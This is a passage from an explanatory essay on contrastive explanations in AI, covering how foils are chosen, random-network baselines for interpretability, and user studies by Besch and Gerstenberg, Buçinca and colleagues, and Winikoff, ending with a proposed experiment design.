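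If we measure how well they line up by multiplying matching numbers and adding the products, we get the double difference again. Let **h** and **h**′ be a component's activations on the two prompts, and **a** and **b** the directions for the two answers. Then

$$(\mathbf{h} - \mathbf{h}') \cdot (\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{b}) = (\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{b}) - (\mathbf{h}'\cdot\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{h}'\cdot\mathbf{b})$$

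The left side uses only one contrast between prompts and one between answers. In the four-score example, two such contrasts were not enough, because each was a single number. Here each is a list of numbers that keeps the direction of the change, so the reduction passes the second test. It works only for a component's direct, linear contribution to the answer. Lining up with the answer also doesn't prove that the component caused it. Patching tests this by changing the component and measuring the result.

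### Contrasting one network with another

A contrastive question can compare different networks as well as different inputs and outputs. Miller's general definition allows this because it counts functions as well as variables as causes. In one of his examples, a classifier outputs "unknown" for a picture of a bee with five legs, while a newer version, which can also read a label someone has attached to the picture, outputs "bee". The explanation includes both the changed function and the attached label.

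He also considers two models that give the same output although one lacks a variable that the other uses. The answer is then a difference in the functions. This question can't be rewritten with "the same outcome both times" as the foil, because the same outcome is already the fact.

When the input and the network both change, we need to know what each network would output for the other's input. Suppose an old network labels one picture "cat" and a new network labels a different picture "dog", with the following score differences (cat minus dog).

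| Picture | Old network | New network |
|---|---|---|
| First picture | 2 | 1 |
| Second picture | 1 | −2 |

Whether we change the picture or the network first, the first change lowers the gap by 1 and the second lowers it by 3, so whichever change comes second looks like the main reason. We can average over the two orders, as Shapley values do, and give each change a score of −2. But the average doesn't show that the output became "dog" only because we made both changes.

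Räz argues that contrasts should cover models and data as well as inputs. He suggests asking first which model produced a decision, and then why its developers used that model rather than another that might have decided differently. He cites Cynthia Rudin's argument that in some settings a black-box model performs no better than one that people can understand. If so, a person may have reason to challenge the decision even if every explanation of the black-box model's output is correct.

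Räz also distinguishes a model from the function it computes. Two models can give the same output for every input and still work differently inside. There would then be no contrast between their outputs to explain, but someone could still ask why the developers chose one model over the other. The answer would probably concern cost or how easy the model is to inspect, and analysing the features of any picture would not reveal it. In van Fraassen's terms, the relevance relation has changed along with the contrast class.

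Comparing networks is also a way to check an explanation. If a method gives much the same explanation for a trained network and for one with random weights, the explanation can't tell us what the trained network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that heat maps, methods that extract concepts from activations, and methods that search for circuits have all produced plausible explanations for networks with random weights. The title refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent brain activity, because they had not corrected for the large number of statistical tests.

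The paper's own example is weaker evidence than the studies it collects. The researchers gave 300 film reviews to a language model with random weights and found activations that correlated with whether a review was positive. They say they would not expect these correlations to remain significant after a correction for multiple tests. Cases are harder when an effect is large compared with chance but not compared with a random network. For example, suppose a simple classifier tells positive from negative reviews 80 per cent of the time using a trained network's activations, and 70 per cent of the time using a random network's. The trained network's result is 30 points better than guessing, but training accounts for only 10 of them.

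The random network is therefore a foil, and researchers have to choose it as carefully as any other. They can randomise all the weights, randomise one block of layers, or use a copy of the network from partway through training, and each comparison isolates something different. Twenty random versions can be enough for the test, because the smallest possible *p*-value is then 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

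Passing such a test doesn't show that an explanation is the only one that fits. In the patching example with two interchangeable components, "the first component restored the gap" and "the second component restored the gap" are equally well supported, and a comparison with a random network would not distinguish them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more varied interventions for cases like this, which here means also testing what happens when both components change together. If those interventions can't separate the explanations, it recommends reporting all that remain.

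## Which alternatives people have in mind when they ask why

Whether someone needs a joint answer depends on which foils they have in mind, and people rarely name them. Someone who sees the label "cat" and asks only "why?" may have expected "dog", may have been unsure between "dog" and "fox", or may just be curious about how the network works. In the running example, the short muzzle is enough for someone who expected "dog", but someone unsure between "dog" and "fox" may also want to know about the collar.

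### Does every why-question have a foil?

The three experimental studies below all cite Miller's survey for the claim that people explain contrastively. According to the survey, they do so even when the question names no foil, as in "Why did Elizabeth open the door?". The foil could be that she left it closed, that she opened the window, or that Michael opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because the heat was a reason to do that as well. Someone with both foils in mind also needs a second reason, such as that the air conditioning was broken.

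Miller writes the general form of a why-question with a single foil, but his claim doesn't limit people to one. He points out that "Elizabeth did not open the door" covers a class of foils. He also reports Lipton's argument that explaining why an event happened rather than not happening means giving all its causes, which is rarely useful. Miller therefore advises designers to find out which foil a person means, by asking or by inferring it from clues such as gestures and eye movements.

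The survey includes a dissenting view from Van Bouwel and Weber. Besides the three kinds of contrast described earlier, they recognise a fourth kind of question, about a plain fact, which they say has no hidden foil. They think people ask plain-fact questions out of curiosity and want an unbroken chain of causes, whereas contrastive questions come from surprise. Miller's case for contrast relies partly on evidence that people ask about what they find abnormal or unexpected, so it is strongest for questions that come from surprise. If Van Bouwel and Weber are right, someone who asks "why cat?" out of curiosity wants an account of how the network reached that label, and contrasts with dog and fox can't replace that account.

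### Working out what someone else meant

Miller reports that people are good at inferring an unstated foil. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, tested how people infer it. They wrote three versions of each of five short scenarios, and 200 people in the United States read all 15. In one scenario, someone asks why Sally opened the window. A group of 51 participants chose what the questioner meant from three options: why Sally, instead of Frank, opened it, why she opened it instead of leaving it closed, or why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning.

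Three other groups of about 50 people judged the same alternatives without seeing the why-question. Besch and Gerstenberg checked how well each group's choices predicted the foils the first group had chosen.

| Measure | What participants answered | Correlation with chosen foil | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior expectation | What could happen next, before learning what Sally did | 0.58 | 33% |
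| Closeness | Which alternative is closest to what happened | 0.62 | 37% |
| Hindsight expectation | What could have happened instead | 0.82 | 67% |

Hindsight expectation was the best predictor of both percentages and individual choices. For individual choices, prior expectation did worse than assuming that all three options were equally likely.

One version of the window scenario suggests why the outcome affects which alternatives people consider. Besch and Gerstenberg told participants that only Frank wanted cooler air, that the air conditioning worked better than opening the window, and that it was hotter outside than inside. Before we know what happened, Frank seems likely to act. Once we learn that Sally opened the window, we may suppose that she was hot too or wanted to do Frank a favour, and the obvious alternative is that she turned on the air conditioning instead. Similarly, someone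 who expected a picture of a car but then saw the label "cat" may wonder why it wasn't "dog".

Hindsight expectation did well partly because of how it was measured, since asking what could have happened instead is close to asking for a foil. The poor result for prior expectation is more informative, and suggests that a system shouldn't simply use whatever a person expected beforehand as the foil.

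People had to choose one option for each question, so they could not report more than one foil. If 60 per cent chose the air conditioning and 40 per cent chose Frank, that could be because each person had a single foil in mind, or because everyone had both and picked the one that seemed more important. The options also overlap. If Frank had opened the window instead of Sally, it would also be true that Sally did not open it. Someone who chose "instead of not opening it" may have meant that she could have done nothing, or a compound foil that covers every alternative.

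The study also had no real questioner whose meaning participants could get right or wrong, so it measured agreement rather than accuracy. Participants often disagreed. Besch and Gerstenberg compared one half of the participants with the other using cross-entropy, which measures how badly one set of percentages predicts another. The average was 0.86. Complete agreement would give a value near 0, and predicting an even split between three options always gives 1.10.

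They put the same questions to four language models, 50 times each. Llama-3.1-70B's most frequent foil matched people's most frequent choice in 12 of the 15 cases, compared with 10 for GPT-5.2, 6 for Mistral-7B and 5 for Qwen2.5-7B. Random guessing would match 5 on average. The cross-entropy between people's choices and the models' ranged from 1.65 for Llama to 2.63 for Qwen. All four therefore predicted people's choices worse than an even split across the options would, which happens when a model almost never chooses an option that many people choose.

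The models' choices of foil were also not reliably related to their own answers about what could have happened instead. Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that people may have to state the foil when they ask a chatbot why something happened. The newest of the four models is from 2025, so later models may do better.

### Using a person's likely choice as the foil

The system in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) predicted the foil so that people didn't have to state it. It recommended one of seven exercises for an invented person and explained why that exercise was better than the one people would probably choose. For Natalie, who is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible, it recommended pilates and compared it with resistance training, which builds muscle well but does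 less for flexibility.

To predict the foil, the researchers collected 100 choices from 20 people who had no AI support. They used these to fit a linear model that scores each exercise by how well it suits a person's fitness, goals and preferences. The foil was the highest-scoring exercise other than the one the system recommended. The model was right 69 per cent of the time when predicting which of two exercises people would prefer, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They used the same model for everyone, so the foil was what an average person would choose, although people's choices varied considerably.

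The system calculated its recommendations with another linear score, using weights based on an expert's judgements. To explain a contrast, it subtracted the foil's score from the recommendation's on each dimension, such as flexibility. As with linear attributions, the same subtraction would work for a second or third foil, but every explanation in the study used only one foil.

The main experiment had 628 participants after exclusions. They chose exercises for five invented people without help, then for 14 with one of five kinds of support, and then for another five without help. The measure of learning is the share of correct answers in the last part, adjusted for performance in the first.

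| Kind of support | Accuracy with support | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Reasons for the recommendation, with no foil | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Contrast with the participant's own choice, shown after choosing | 0.57 | 0.43 |

Participants who saw the contrast with the predicted choice learned significantly more than those who saw reasons with no foil, and the two groups' accuracy with AI support did not differ significantly. The comparison with the group that had no AI support is less reliable, because the researchers removed people who scored below 20 per cent only from the groups with support, which could have raised those groups' averages.

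The evidence that the choice of foil matters is weaker. The predicted foil led to more learning than a random one, but the difference was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise usually suited the invented person in some way. Participants whose own choice served as the foil did not learn significantly more than those who saw no foil. However, they saw the explanation only after choosing, and when they agreed with the system, it had no foil. This result therefore doesn't show that a person's actual foil is a poor one.

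A single foil can also leave out the alternative that matters most. The researchers made the system give a wrong recommendation in four of the 14 cases, and in those cases the foil was wrong too. Participants with AI support answered these cases correctly 14 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for those without it. The contrastive explanations did not make people significantly less likely to follow the bad advice. A second foil might have drawn attention to the correct exercise, but the researchers did not test this.

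### Shorter explanations and what they leave out

Naming a foil can make an explanation shorter, because it lets us leave out reasons that don't separate the fact from the foil. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, measured this for belief-desire-intention agents, which are programs that choose actions using explicit beliefs, goals and plans. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card so that it can get coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation of this action has six parts:

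- The agent's goal was to get kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann, who has better coffee in her office, was out.
- It ranked its own card above a colleague's.
- It ranked kitchen coffee above coffee from a shop.

The explanation of why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's needs only the second and fifth parts.

If the person doesn't name a foil, Winikoff's method finds every action that could have replaced the actual one, explains the contrast with each, and includes every reason from these explanations. The joint answer is therefore the union of the single answers, so the reduction passes the second test by definition. Applying the definitions to the coffee example gives all six reasons again, because the explanation for one possible foil, going to the shop, already contains all six, including Ann's absence, which has nothing to do with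 the shop. The method therefore doesn't shorten the explanation here unless the person names a foil. The combined list also doesn't record which reason counts against which foil.

Winikoff compared full and contrastive explanations using 1,000 randomly generated plans. Once the full explanation had more than about ten parts, the median length of the contrastive one stayed roughly constant, so the difference in length grew as full explanations got longer. Part of this difference arises because Winikoff also assumes that someone who asks about a particular action was not surprised by the earlier ones, and leaves out the conditions that made those earlier actions possible. Each comparison used a single foil, so the results don't show how much naming several would shorten an explanation.

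He then tested the explanations on people, and analysed 104 of the 161 responses after checks on attention and consistency. Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. One group saw full explanations, another saw contrastive ones, and a third saw none. At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive explanations for all six scenarios. They preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two, and had no significant preference in the other two.

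Contrastive explanations led to significantly higher trust than full explanations, by about half a point on a five-point scale for each system. The two groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the explanations' quality and level of detail.

In two of the six scenarios, people who saw a full explanation were significantly less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who saw no explanation. Winikoff writes that full explanations also reduced trust, but that difference was not significant. He suggests that explanations may lower confidence when they are too long or complex. The study did not test whether people understood the systems better, and how people feel can be a poor guide to understanding. In the exercise study, how competent participants felt barely correlated with how much they learned.

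A badly chosen foil may explain why people preferred the full explanation in one of the pancake scenarios. The foil was flipping the pancake by throwing it, so the contrastive explanation left out the fact that the pancake was ready to flip. Anyone who wondered why the robot had flipped the pancake instead of waiting would not have learned the reason. Winikoff suggests this interpretation after seeing the results, and recommends letting people name the foil themselves.

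The savings in length may not carry over from these agents to neural networks. An agent's program contains its reasons explicitly, so naming a foil can remove whole branches of the plan from the explanation. A network's output may depend on almost every pixel, and so may the gap between two outputs. In the running example, naming "dog" as the foil removes the collar from the explanation, but naming "fox" removes nothing. For a network with 1,000 labels, a list of every feature that counts against at least one foil could cover most of the picture. The problem of choosing the wrong foil is more likely to carry over, because it depends on what the person wants to know and not on how the system works.

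### How to test joint answers against separate ones

Neither these studies nor the earlier user studies of heat maps and language-model contrasts compared a joint answer with separate ones. Some evidence suggests that naming one foil helps people, but these studies don't estimate what a second would add.

An experiment could first find out how many foils people have in mind. We could show them pictures for which a network has three plausible labels, tell them which label it gave, and ask which others they would have expected. They could list as many as they liked, or none. Because they would be reporting their own foils, we would not have to guess them.

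We could then explain each output using one attribution method and randomly assign people to one of four groups:

1. The first sees the contrast with the runner-up only.
2. The second sees a separate contrast for each foil.
3. The third sees the same separate contrasts and the probability of each foil.
4. The fourth sees one joint contrast with all the foils.

To test understanding, we could ask people whether hiding a feature would increase or decrease cat's lead over dog, over fox, and over the two together. Some pictures should contain a feature like the short muzzle, which favours cat against both foils, and others one like the drooping ears, which has opposite effects on the two leads. Every group should see the same total number of highlighted features, so that explanation length doesn't help or hurt any group.

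The separate contrasts should help most with the questions about single foils. For features like the drooping ears, the second group lacks the information to answer the question about both foils together. The third group could work out the answer from the contrasts and the probabilities, but may not manage it in practice, since most participants in the tutorial that Alvarez-Melis and colleagues ran had trouble with prior probabilities. If the third group does worse than the fourth on this question, a joint answer is useful to people even when the separate answers determine it mathematically.

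The experiment would need more than 900people in total. In the exercise study, the difference in learning between the predicted and random foils was about a quarter of a standard deviation (0.26). An 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size between two groups requires about 230 people in each.
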